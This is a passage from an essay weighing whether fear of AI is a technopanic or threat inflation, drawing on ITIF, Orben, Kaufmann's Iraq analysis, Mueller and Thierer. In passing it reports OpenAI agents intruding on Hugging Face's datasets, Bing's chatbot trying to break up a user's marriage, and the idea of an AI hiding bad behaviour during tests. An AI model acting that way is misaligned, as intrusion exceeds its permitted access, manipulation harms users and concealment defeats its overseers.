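Grady and Castro date the start of the cycle for generative AI to 2014, when Ian Goodfellow proposed generating images with two competing neural networks. Fake videos of politicians caused some worry over the next few years, but much of the coverage was hopeful. The mood changed in 2022, after an artist won a state fair prize with an AI-generated picture and a Google employee claimed that a chatbot had become sentient. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. By the end of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority had banned it,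 and more than 25,000 people had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, including Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company within a month.

In ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (1 May 2023), Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage, approaching the Height of Hysteria. They accepted that some risks were real, including deepfakes, new cybersecurity threats and disputes over intellectual property. They also thought that many past fears had not come true partly because societies and markets adapted. Still, they wanted to pause new laws until the final stage of the cycle. Later opinion polls can show whether fear has fallen as they expected.

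A lawmaker who follows their advice could wait forever. The last stage begins when most people have stopped being afraid, so it never arrives if the danger is real and people stay afraid of it. Waiting makes sense only for someone who already knows that the fear is groundless, which the curve can't show.

Grady and Castro also make a technical argument that doesn't depend on history. When Senator Chris Murphy said that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, they replied that it could only parrot what people had already written. If that were true of all such systems, there would be little reason to worry about loss of control. But that claim is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the OpenAI agents that targeted Hugging Face's datasets in July 2026.

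ITIF's position had changed little by early 2026. In *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?*, Atkinson (2026) again invoked the tech panic cycle and wrote that people used to exaggerate the benefits of a new technology but now mostly exaggerate its harms. He listed fourteen claims about AI that he considered incorrect, including that it kills jobs, raises electricity rates, undermines learning and steals artists' work. The list does not include extinction or loss of control. He urged Congress to "do no harm", invest in data centres and improve the system for retraining workers.

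Atkinson dismisses fourteen claims in one sentence, though economists can measure some of them, such as the effect on electricity rates. He also makes a more modest argument. He grants that cars kill people and that computers put typists out of work, but says the benefits of new technology have always vastly outweighed the harms. This argument is easier to defend than the curve because it doesn't require the fears to have been false.

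### The Pessimists Archive

The best-known collection of old technology fears is the Pessimists Archive, run by the writer and technologist Louis Anslow. Freethink's *Louis Anslow* describes it as a project to remind people of the hysteria that often greets new technologies and trends. He publishes old newspaper cuttings and short histories about the bicycle, the typewriter, the Walkman and dozens of other things that once caused alarm. Sometimes people underestimated a new technology instead. The archive has reprinted a January 1987 cutting in which a North Dakota newspaper reports that students are fleeing computer studies as the "fad" fades.

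Anslow has applied this history to AI since the start of the current boom. In March 2023 he published a piece on a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs. He has also argued that the US government's attempt to ban fake photographs in 1912 has lessons for regulating AI-made images. In early 2026, when a New York bill proposed to stop people using AI for legal help, his newsletter described how the state had stopped free legal advice on the radio in 1936 after legal associations protested (Reletter, *Pessimists Archive Newsletter*). The comparison works for motives, since lawyers had business to lose both times, but the radio case can't show whether a chatbot gives sound legal advice.

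In an interview on *New Podcast*, Anslow discusses what he calls the "Frankenstein fallacy" and argues that elites in English-speaking countries are the most pessimistic about AI. He does not reject every fear, however. McBride introduces the interview by saying that panic over AI is nothing new, but promises a discussion of the one AI fear that deserves to be taken seriously.

In a guest post for the newsletter, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, McKenzie (2023) goes further and compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would bring mass famine. World population doubled, but agricultural efficiency tripled and the predicted famines did not come. McKenzie blames such ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, a reminder that a false alarm can do terrible harm. He also asks, fairly,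 by what date Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong if nothing has happened.

The parallel with Ehrlich doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong, but McKenzie also makes arguments about AI that don't depend on it. Yudkowsky often compares fighting a rogue AI to a child playing chess against a computer. McKenzie objects that chess has fixed rules and that a machine can improve by playing itself millions of times, while the real world offers neither fixed rules nor that kind of practice. He adds that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns.

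### The base rate of failed alarms

Sceptics can build a stronger argument from this history than most of them do, because a record of past alarms is direct evidence of how likely a new danger is to be real, while explaining away an alarm doesn't change the prior odds. For two centuries, newspapers, doctors and distinguished men have confidently warned about new technologies, and most of the disasters never happened. Those who gave the warnings often insisted that their case was different. Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, has said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but Grady and Castro found newspapers that had accused bicycles of driving people insane. Someone who can't distinguish a new alarm from the old ones should expect it to be wrong too.

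It is possible to put a rough number on this. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, assumes that the cases are alike and that the observer starts with no view. If *s* out of *n* past alarms turned out to be right, the chance that the next one will be right is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After fifty alarms and no disasters, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2 percent, that the next alarm will prove right. After two hundred false alarms, the chance is about half a percent. A sceptic can fairly use such figures against someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent but gives no reasons specific to AI.

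A 2 percent chance that the Walkman will seriously harm young people would be a good reason to stop worrying about it, but a 2 percent chance of human extinction would be an emergency. The base rate therefore works best against fears of moderate harm. To dismiss catastrophic AI risk, a sceptic needs a much lower probability than any plausible list of past panics can support.

Nobody has properly counted *s* and *n*. To do so, a researcher would have to list alarms regardless of how each one ended, and the list would have to include the warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol.

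### Why the research starts again each time

The psychologist Amy Orben studied the same history and drew a different lesson from it. She had spent about three years of her Oxford doctorate on social media and young people when she found a 1941 article in *The Journal of Pediatrics* that concluded more than half of children were addicted to radio dramas. She told the writer Jason Feifer that it felt like exactly the conversation she had been having, only eighty years earlier. Feifer tells the story in a book extract in Future, a publication of the investment firm a16z.

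Orben named her theory after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. In her account, a new technology changes how children or other vulnerable people behave, and the public connects the change with some larger existing worry. Politicians take up the issue because a technology is easier to blame than inequality. Researchers receive grants and rush out studies. The media report the results, and politicians act on them before anyone knows much. Then another technology comes along and the process starts over.

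In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben blames the repetition partly on psychology as a field. Researchers have no theory of how technologies in general affect people, so work on radio did not help those who studied television, and their work in turn was of little use for studying social media. As a result, in her view, policies to make sure society benefits from technology arrive too late. She does not conclude that the concerns are baseless, and she would like governments to have good evidence sooner, whereas ITIF wants them to wait until the fear has passed.

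Orben's own doubts about the harm of social media came from reanalysing data from earlier studies, in which technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in young people's wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes. These correlations can't show what causes what, but unlike a 1941 article on radio, they are evidence about social media.

Her cycle fits worries about children and AI companions well, because psychologists have something to measure there. It is much less useful for worries about extinction. As a remedy, she suggested to Feifer that researchers work out what people will be panicking about in five or ten years and start collecting data now. For AI companions, psychologists would have had to start before ChatGPT existed.

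## AI fear as threat inflation

In Orben's cycle, politicians respond to a worry that the public already has. Scholars of threat inflation focus on the people in power, who may create the worry themselves. Their standard case is the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which the American government justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons that turned out not to exist.

### What counts as inflation

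Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as any attempt by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that many scholars, including several contributors to their own book, find this definition imperfect.

The elites in their book are mostly presidents and senior officials. In the case of AI, the term would also cover chief executives and eminent scientists. Fear that arises among ordinary people without elites encouraging it is not threat inflation.

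Threat inflation is an attempt to cause alarm, so a claim can be inflated even if nobody believes it, whereas a moral panic requires alarm that spreads. The attempt doesn't have to be dishonest either. Scholars disagree about whether George W. Bush's administration was opportunistic or sincere about Iraq, and psychologists have found that people who appear self-serving often believe they are acting for the good of the cause.

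Scope is how much harm a threat could do, and urgency is how soon. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that leaving Saddam Hussein with his weapons for "a few more months or years is not an option". Someone could have agreed with Powell about the weapons and still thought there was time for more inspections. Similarly, a person can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and that it is fifty years away.

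The standard of a disinterested analysis causes the most trouble. Realists, who think that states must always guard against one another because no higher authority protects them, doubt that anyone can apply it while a threat is being assessed. No leader in 2002 could be certain that Iraq had no hidden weapons, and preparing for the worst is a reasonable response to uncertainty. Realists see most of what critics call inflation as disagreement about worst cases, which only hindsight can settle.

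Kaufmann offers a partial way round this problem. He lists four signs of inflation, any one of which is enough:

- **Implausibility.** The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- **Uniform pessimism.** The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- **Double standards.** Alarming evidence gets an easier test than reassuring evidence.
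- **Circularity.** Officials cited Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

Implausibility is the only sign of threat inflation that a reader must judge against the views of disinterested experts. The other signs can be found in the argument itself. This is useful for AI, because experts disagree so widely about catastrophe that few estimates are clearly outside the range of expert opinion. For example, someone might treat an AI system's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Without separate evidence of hiding, this is a double standard, whatever the true risk.

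### How the case for war succeeded

Kaufmann finds all four signs in the case for invading Iraq. Until 2002, most American experts thought that Hussein was a danger to his neighbours but that the United States could contain him. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction because the result would be "national obliteration". The administration avoided this consensus by changing the question to whether Hussein would attack Americans. Kaufmann draws on Kenneth Arrow and William Riker, who studied how a side that keeps losing on one issue can win by raising another that splits the majority. Many Democrats who had supported containment were unwilling to rely on it once the alleged threat was to American cities.

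The White House also controlled the intelligence. It released part of an intelligence estimate shortly before Congress voted on the use of force in October 2002, but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one of them, State Department analysts concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were not for nuclear use. Meanwhile, the government was paying for information from defectors linked to an exile group that stood to gain from Hussein's fall.

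Officials then presented the worst case as fact. Bush said in September 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, although a Defense Intelligence Agency report circulating at the time had found no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons. An unnamed official later told ABC News that the administration had not been lying and that it was a matter of emphasis.

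Few people who could have challenged these claims did so. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings that summer and autumn, and none questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. In two weeks of television news in early 2003, over half of the 393 people quoted were American officials, and only 4 percent were Americans who expressed doubt. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent the following March.

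Kaufmann accepts that one case can't show how often this happens, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans unusually ready to believe the worst. His explanation is also disputed. In *Selling the Market Short*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) give competing accounts of the role of public debate.

### Why alarm pays

People can inflate a threat without planning a war. In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), the political scientist John Mueller calculates that international terrorists had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning had, even counting the victims of 11 September. He attributes the much greater fear of terrorism partly to a "terrorism industry" of politicians, officials, journalists and experts.

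People in this industry risk more by playing down a danger than by exaggerating it. If no attack comes, those who predicted one can say their warnings prevented it, but those who were reassuring before an attack have no such excuse. In 2004 experts expected terrorists to strike the Athens Olympics, both American party conventions or the presidential election. When nothing happened, some argued that Osama bin Laden was saving his resources for the months after the vote.

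Officials face the same incentive in private. *The Dangers of Alarmism* (Mueller, 2015) describes the Threat Matrix, a list of possible plots that the FBI and CIA used in their daily briefings after 2001. Nobody wanted to remove an entry in case it turned out to be real. One entry was a threat from the Philippines to attack the United States unless it paid blackmail money. The threat came from an email that demanded an absurdly large sum and ended "MUHAHAHA". The FBI traced the sender, and the local police visited his parents.

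*Simplicity and Spook* (Mueller, 2005) describes the same habit in the Cold War, recalling that the CIA projected in 1960 that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of the American one by 2000. Mueller doesn't think governments always exaggerate threats, however. They underestimated Hitler, and he suspects the memory of this mistake made their successors too fearful.

Mueller acknowledged in his article on the terrorism industry that the alarmism owes more to the inclinations of the industry's customers than to its own. He and Mark Stewart developed this view in a later paper on public opinion for the Cato Institute, where they concluded that fear of terrorism came mainly from the public and that leaders were "playing to the galleries". If they are right, one of the best-known examples of threat inflation only partly fits the definition, since the elites were mostly repeating a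 fear that already existed.

The incentives are partly different for AI. Someone who predicts an AI disaster that never comes can credit safety research, as Mueller would expect. But while an official who ignored a terrorist plot could expect a congressional inquiry, if AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to punish those who had dismissed the risk. Mueller's argument therefore works better for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack by AI agents. Companies that sell AI also have a reason to reassure people, because customers want products they can trust.

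### Inflating the danger of catastrophe

James Lewis argued against AI alarm from within security studies in a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that has threatened humanity's existence, and that films from *On the Beach* to *Godzilla* taught people to expect the same of other inventions. He adds that Americans lost confidence in their institutions' ability to manage change after the 2001 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in the Middle East. Companies and commentators have discovered that predictions of doom attract an audience, so each warning leads to more. Lewis would not mind if this were only publicity, but he fears it will lead to laws that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

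Lewis asserts that the warnings are false without trying to show it. He writes that the question "is not whether they are right, since they are not", and goes on to ask why people make them. His nuclear example is also a problem for his position, because no technology had threatened humanity's existence before 1945, and anyone who relied on that record would have been wrong about the bomb.

Tom Johansmeyer makes a narrower argument in *AI and Cyber* (2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He compares fear of AI with fear of cyberwar. In 1993, two analysts at the RAND research institute announced that cyberwar was coming. Some twenty years later, the scholar Thomas Rid replied that it had never happened and was unlikely to. Thierer had likewise complained about talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor". Johansmeyer sees the same pattern in warnings about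 AI and cybersecurity, which he says are full of words like "could" and "may" because the people making them lack experience to draw on. He worries that these warnings take attention and money from real problems, including Russian aggression and food security.

This argument is better than Lewis's because it concerns a danger whose record people can check. But that record has changed since Johansmeyer wrote, most obviously with the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. His point about language is also doubtful, because "could" and "may" are the right words for an uncertain danger. The Bush administration misled people by leaving them out.

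Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. In some of the papers, the danger begins when machines become conscious, though observers have no agreed way to detect that. The claims had still reached politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 statement's warning of extinction to the European Parliament, and the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests.

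The review by Bareis and colleagues is good evidence that weak arguments about AI get into journals. It is less informative about the strongest arguments, because they searched for papers in September 2024, before later experiments were published, and left out the books, blogs and commentaries that dominate this debate.

Other critics agree that the danger is inflated but expect the opposite effect on policy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette company executives responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by deciding to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies instead protect themselves by filling the debate with talk of future risks. He thinks companies use these warnings to avoid regulation,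 whereas Lewis thinks the warnings will bring too much of it. Both could happen if lawmakers regulate future systems and neglect present ones. But then neither an increase nor a decrease in regulation would be evidence against the charge of inflation.

### Inflating the danger of losing to China

Scholars and journalists have made the same charge about the race with China. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how American technology and defence circles took this up. CSIS, where Lewis worked, and the defence contractor Booz Allen likened the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work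 on facial recognition would mean falling behind China.

Zuckerberg's answer resembles the tactic Kaufmann describes. Facebook was losing the argument about privacy, and China was a second issue on which many of its critics might side with it.

Politicians of both parties now talk this way. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* describes a 2021 report by a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which said that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said that America had to win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for regulation that "does not slow us down". *The three main doctrines on the future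 of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that many of those who promote the race would gain from it through investment or looser rules. He thinks the real race is between American companies.

Some of the officials involved probably believed what they said. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an account of background conversations with senior members of the Biden administration, who were blunter about beating China in private than in public. On Iraq, by contrast, the secret assessments were more cautious than the speeches. The Biden officials' bluntness in private is evidence against deliberate deception, although sincere people can still inflate a threat.

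*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a false alarm about a race can start a real one. The warnings about Iraq, by contrast, did not lead it to acquire weapons. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the chatbot's success made the Chinese government anxious about losing ground. Psychologists would expect the fundamental attribution error to make matters worse. People explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their character, so each government will see its own data centres as a precaution and the other's as a sign of aggression.

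### Securitisation

Much of the academic writing on AI and security uses the term "securitisation" rather than "threat inflation". In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain it as a process of persuasion in which a political actor tells an audience that something they value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the actor can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not permit.

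Someone who calls a threat inflated is claiming that the concern is too great for the danger. Securitisation describes only how people treat an issue. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments would securitise it at once, and they would be right to. An exaggerated fear may also never lead to emergency measures. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that securitisation largely drives talk of an AI cold war, but that finding alone doesn't establish whether China is a serious threat.

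Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some described threats, with a named adversary and a call for urgent action, while others described risks, meaning more diffuse harms that regulators can monitor and reduce. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly described risks. The technical organisations tended to describe a danger to all of humanity, which would require countries to cooperate. That cooperation becomes harder when governments treat AI as a contest between nations.

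The study covers only 25 texts, which the researchers chose themselves, so it can't show how common each way of speaking is. But it helps explain why the same people rarely make both charges of inflation. People who fear for humanity have a reason to slow down together with China, while fear for the United States is a reason to speed up without it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to manage AI as a risk, through ordinary regulation.

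### How far the comparison with Iraq goes

Campaigners for AI safety have very little of the power that Kaufmann describes. They have no secret intelligence and no control over government agencies. They can exaggerate, but they can't silence opponents as a wartime White House can, and their critics have answered them publicly from the start. Politicians haven't been especially compliant either. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative, and that they moved away from the subject at the 2025 Paris AI summit. California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

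The comparison with threat inflation is closer for the AI race with China. The American government has classified information about Chinese technology, and a president has more authority on foreign threats than any outside expert. Politicians who question the race also risk looking weak, as Democrats did if they opposed the Iraq war.

AI companies hold a different kind of private information. They see how a new model behaves before anyone else does, and they decide which results to publish. This gives them some of the control that the White House had over intelligence, but they may use it differently. The Bush administration withheld evidence that would have calmed the public, whereas a company about to release a product has more reason to withhold evidence that would alarm people. Outsiders depend on what the company tells them until the model is on sale and they can test it themselves.

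After the invasion of Iraq, Kaufmann proposed making it harder for political leaders to interfere with intelligence analysts, for example by giving agency heads longer terms. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let outside testers examine unreleased models and publish their findings, including results that make the danger look smaller.

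## How the case for permissionless innovation joins two theories

Kaufmann wanted to protect the analysts who check whether a threat is real. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer draws a different lesson from threat inflation, which is that governments should usually leave new technologies alone. In 2013, when he worked at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Thierer combined threat inflation with the theory of moral panics to argue against regulating the internet. He and his allies now use much the same argument against AI laws. It has five steps:

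1. People who want to regulate a new information technology usually appeal to fear, and their appeals follow a set pattern.
2. They make the fear persuasive by inflating the threat, and this drives technopanics.
3. Technopanics lead to precautionary rules, which restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm.
4. Precautionary rules cost more than they save, because people can no longer learn by trial and error.
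5. Governments should therefore allow new technologies by default and help people cope with any problems that appear.

### From fear to rules

Thierer takes the pattern of a fear appeal from Douglas Walton, a scholar of argumentation. In a fear appeal, a speaker describes a frightening situation, says it will happen if the listener does a certain thing, and concludes that the listener should not do it. Thierer's example is the case against violent video games. Campaigners say these games make children violent, so letting children play them will lead to attacks. Thierer replies that researchers still dispute the link, that a child's upbringing may matter more, that children react differently, and that parents can screen games without a government ban.

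Those are fair objections to one campaign. But Thierer also calls arguments of this type logical fallacies, and they aren't always fallacious. "If you touch that wire you'll be electrocuted, so don't touch it" has the same pattern and is good advice if the wire is live. His own warning that precaution will bring economic stagnation fits the pattern too. The strength of each argument depends on the evidence for its premises.

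Thierer attributes the spread of panics to "fear cycles", in which researchers, campaigners, journalists and politicians reinforce one another. He adds a psychological cause, the third-person effect, which W. Phillips Davison described in 1983. People expect the media to influence others more than themselves, so they may want to censor material that they're sure hasn't harmed them. This could help explain the fear that faked videos will mislead voters, but not the fear of extinction, because people who warn of extinction expect it to affect them too.

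Thierer's examples give mixed support to the claim that panics become policy. In 2006 a bill to ban social networking sites in publicly funded schools and libraries passed the House with 410 votes, then died in the Senate. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates campaigned against matching advertisements to the text of emails. Lawmakers did nothing, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people used the service. Precaution can also arise without a panic. Thierer describes school and park administrators who removed climbing frames because they feared injuries and lawsuits.

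He relies mainly on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for the drawbacks of precaution. Wildavsky warned in 1988 against "trial without error". If people must know how an action will turn out before they take it, they can't do anything, and old hazards keep causing harm that a new invention might have reduced. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that an inventor can never prove the absence of harm, so a rule that demands such proof is a ban.

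Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harm in advance, with resilience, the ability to cope and recover. Thierer expands this into four responses to risk, from the most restrictive to the least:

- **Prohibition.** The government bans a product or suppresses the technology.
- **Anticipatory regulation.** It controls how people use the technology, for example through licences or restrictive default settings.
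- **Resilience.** Schools, companies and public agencies prepare people through education, labels and tools such as parental controls.
- **Adaptation.** People learn from experience and develop new habits and social norms.

*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) makes "innovation allowed" the default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance. Societies rely on adaptation for hammers, even though hammers injure and occasionally kill people. Thierer prefers resilience or adaptation for nearly all information technology.

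### The AI technopanic

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applied this argument to AI. The Abundance Institute, where Barkley was director of public policy, published it that May. The paper accepts that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly. It criticises people who talk of extinction and divides them into two groups. Those who practise "Panic-as-a-Business" say that a superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity, so all resources should go to preventing this. The paper puts non-profits associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, in this group. Companies that practise "AI Panic Marketing" describe their product as almost godlike and then advertise their efforts to tame it.

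One of these groups wants to stop the technology and the other wants to sell it. Both warn of extinction, which is some evidence that the warnings don't have a single motive.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list four signs of a technopanic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike powers or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*
- calls for sweeping regulation
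- a failure to consider trade-offs

Counting calls for sweeping regulation as a sign of panic makes the argument circular, because a proposal is taken as evidence that its author is panicking, and the panic is then a reason to reject the proposal. A defender could answer that the signs count only in combination, and that people who weigh the downsides of their proposals should not be counted as panicking. But the paper's leading example is Yudkowsky, who openly stated the trade-off in his extreme proposal when he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large AI training runs.

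The paper links alarm to policy by citing proposals that had reached governments. A report that the State Department commissioned for $250,000 recommended outlawing AI models above a certain level of computing power. The British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce soon after he had proposed confining work on "God-like AI" to a secure facility, which he called an island. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues warn that fear at its peak has produced some of the worst American policies, including the internment of Japanese people in the Second World War. This comparison is also a fear appeal, because internment took away people's liberty on the basis of their ancestry and most AI bills would do nothing similar.

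Their main advice to policymakers is to act on actual harms and not on hypothetical ones.

### The campaign against state laws

By April 2024 American state legislators had introduced nearly 600 AI bills, according to a count that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite. That spring Thierer proposed that Congress declare a "learning period", during which states could not regulate AI. Such a ban would be a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

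In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Thierer argued for a moratorium at a House hearing the same week. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1, but efforts to block state AI laws continued. In October David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department set up a task force to do so in January 2026.

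Sacks was accusing Anthropic of threat inflation. Even if he was right about Anthropic, it wouldn't follow that Congress should override the states, because alarm can distort federal laws as easily as state ones.

Thierer's 2013 article contains an argument against pre-emption. He wrote that when a government decides for a whole society how to avoid a risk, it prevents experiments with other ways of managing that risk. States with different AI laws are running such experiments. A defender can reply that Thierer meant choices by individuals, households and organisations, and that a state imposes its rules from above just as Congress does. Companies that sell one model nationwide may also have to build it to suit the strictest state. This reply is good for rules on how companies develop models, but much weaker for rules on how a state's own police or schools use them.

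Supporters of pre-emption also use fear, warning that a patchwork of state laws will help China win the AI race. Thierer had already made a more general version of this point in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), where he quoted a scientist's warning that cultures which block technology will eventually be "dominated by those that embrace it". By then he had moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank.

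### Alarm and inflation are separate

Campaigners who inflate a threat don't always cause a technopanic, which can also start without them. Thierer describes a frenzy of indignation over Gmail, but hundreds of millions of people signed up. If campaigners inflated that threat, they did not cause a panic among users.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues show that alarm about AI rose and that some people used extreme language, but not that the language caused the rise. They cite two Monmouth University surveys, in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the human race rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. Monmouth published the second survey on 15 February 2023. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out in March and the extinction statement in May, so neither can have contributed to that increase.

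They date the turning point in press coverage to the day after the Monmouth survey, when Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage. Roose may have made too much of the conversation, but his readers were reacting to something a product had done.

The paper also cites interviews with early signatories of the pause letter. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and many cared more about present problems. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. The interviews are decent evidence that the letter overstated what its supporters believed, but they are also evidence that many of those supporters were not panicking.

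Thierer answers this objection by saying that people in a fear cycle may reinforce one another "either wittingly or unwittingly", so his account doesn't require anyone to inflate a threat on purpose. But if intent isn't required, "threat inflation" means little more than exaggeration. The grants, marketing and media attention that take up much of the 2024 paper are then no longer evidence for it, and a critic has to show that the claims of danger are false.

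### The premise about costs

Suppose that a threat really is exaggerated. A rule against it may still be worth having. Roughly, a rule is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* × *r* > *K*,

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* is its size, *r* is the share of the expected harm that the rule would prevent, and *K* is what the rule costs, including lost innovation. Someone who exposes an exaggeration shows that *p* or *H* is lower than campaigners claimed, and learns nothing about *r* or *K*.

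Suppose campaigners claim that a new kind of AI fraud will cost the public $10 billion a year, when the expected loss is $1 billion. Despite the exaggeration, a rule that prevented half of the fraud would save $500 million a year, and would be worth having if it cost less than that.

Thierer argues separately that *K* is high. He points out in *Permissionless Innovation* that commercial use of the internet was illegal until 1989, and that hardly anyone foresaw what people would do with it once the restrictions ended. This shows how large an unseen loss can be. But the ban was a condition of using a government network rather than a precaution against danger, so it is weak evidence of how much is lost to safety rules. Nuclear power is a better example. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that fear of radiation held it back for decades and that closing existing plants causes more deaths than it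 prevents. They also blame precaution for the small size of Europe's digital industry, which is harder to show, since Europe differs from the United States in many other ways.

Harms can also be unseen. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the benefits of innovation as typically concrete, immediate and easy for private parties to capture. A company that expects such benefits will defend them in public, but people whom a product may harm in ten years usually don't know they are at risk.

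Thierer's defenders can fairly say that he accepts a role for law. His 2013 article sets out a procedure in which officials identify a harm, compare the costs and benefits of acting, look for less restrictive remedies, and measure the results of any rule they adopt. He prefers contract law, fraud law and the enforcement of companies' own promises. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to make Google and Facebook accept twenty years of privacy audits. An official who followed Thierer's procedure might well regulate the imaginary fraud.

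That position is more careful than the word "technopanic" suggests, and the word can discourage people from doing the calculation. A lawmaker who has already decided that a bill is a symptom of hysteria has little reason to estimate what it would cost. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* presents a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who object that some American and British policymakers treat precaution as luddism.

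### Errors that people can survive

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Thierer quotes the economist Tim Harford, who says that adapting requires confidence that "the cost of failure is a cost we will be able to bear". Thierer's main example, the playground, meets this condition because most falls do little damage. He cites research in which children hurt in a fall before the age of nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers.

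Thierer's 2013 blog post *Planning for Hypothetical Horribles in Tech Policy Debates* mocked 21 fears about technology, including the fear that hackers would take over his car and drive it off a bridge. Two years later, researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The danger was real, and resilience worked well as a response. The post also mocked the fear that robots would take all our jobs and then enslave us, but if that ever happened, we could not fix it afterwards with a recall.

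Thierer has always made exceptions for catastrophe. In 2013 he wrote that prohibition may be right for uranium, because its unrestricted use could cause catastrophic loss of life. Most citizens are not allowed to own it. Ten years later he accepted that some precautionary regulation may be necessary for "killer robots", autonomous weapons whose risks he called tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. He also thought precaution might be needed for automated policing with facial recognition.

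His position on uranium is close to that of some defenders of precaution. *Risky Business*, a post on a London School of Economics blog, summarises an argument by Read and colleagues that the precautionary principle should decide a question only when the possible harm is systemic and irreversible, such as extinction. If both sides accept such a rule, they disagree mainly about whether advanced AI falls under it. A history of panics can't settle that disagreement, because the case for controlling a technology like AI depends on what it can do, as it does with uranium.

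A good record with earlier technologies also doesn't show that every error is survivable. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that innovation has so far been overwhelmingly positive on balance. It adds that good governance may have contributed to this, and that the most important risks may not have appeared yet.

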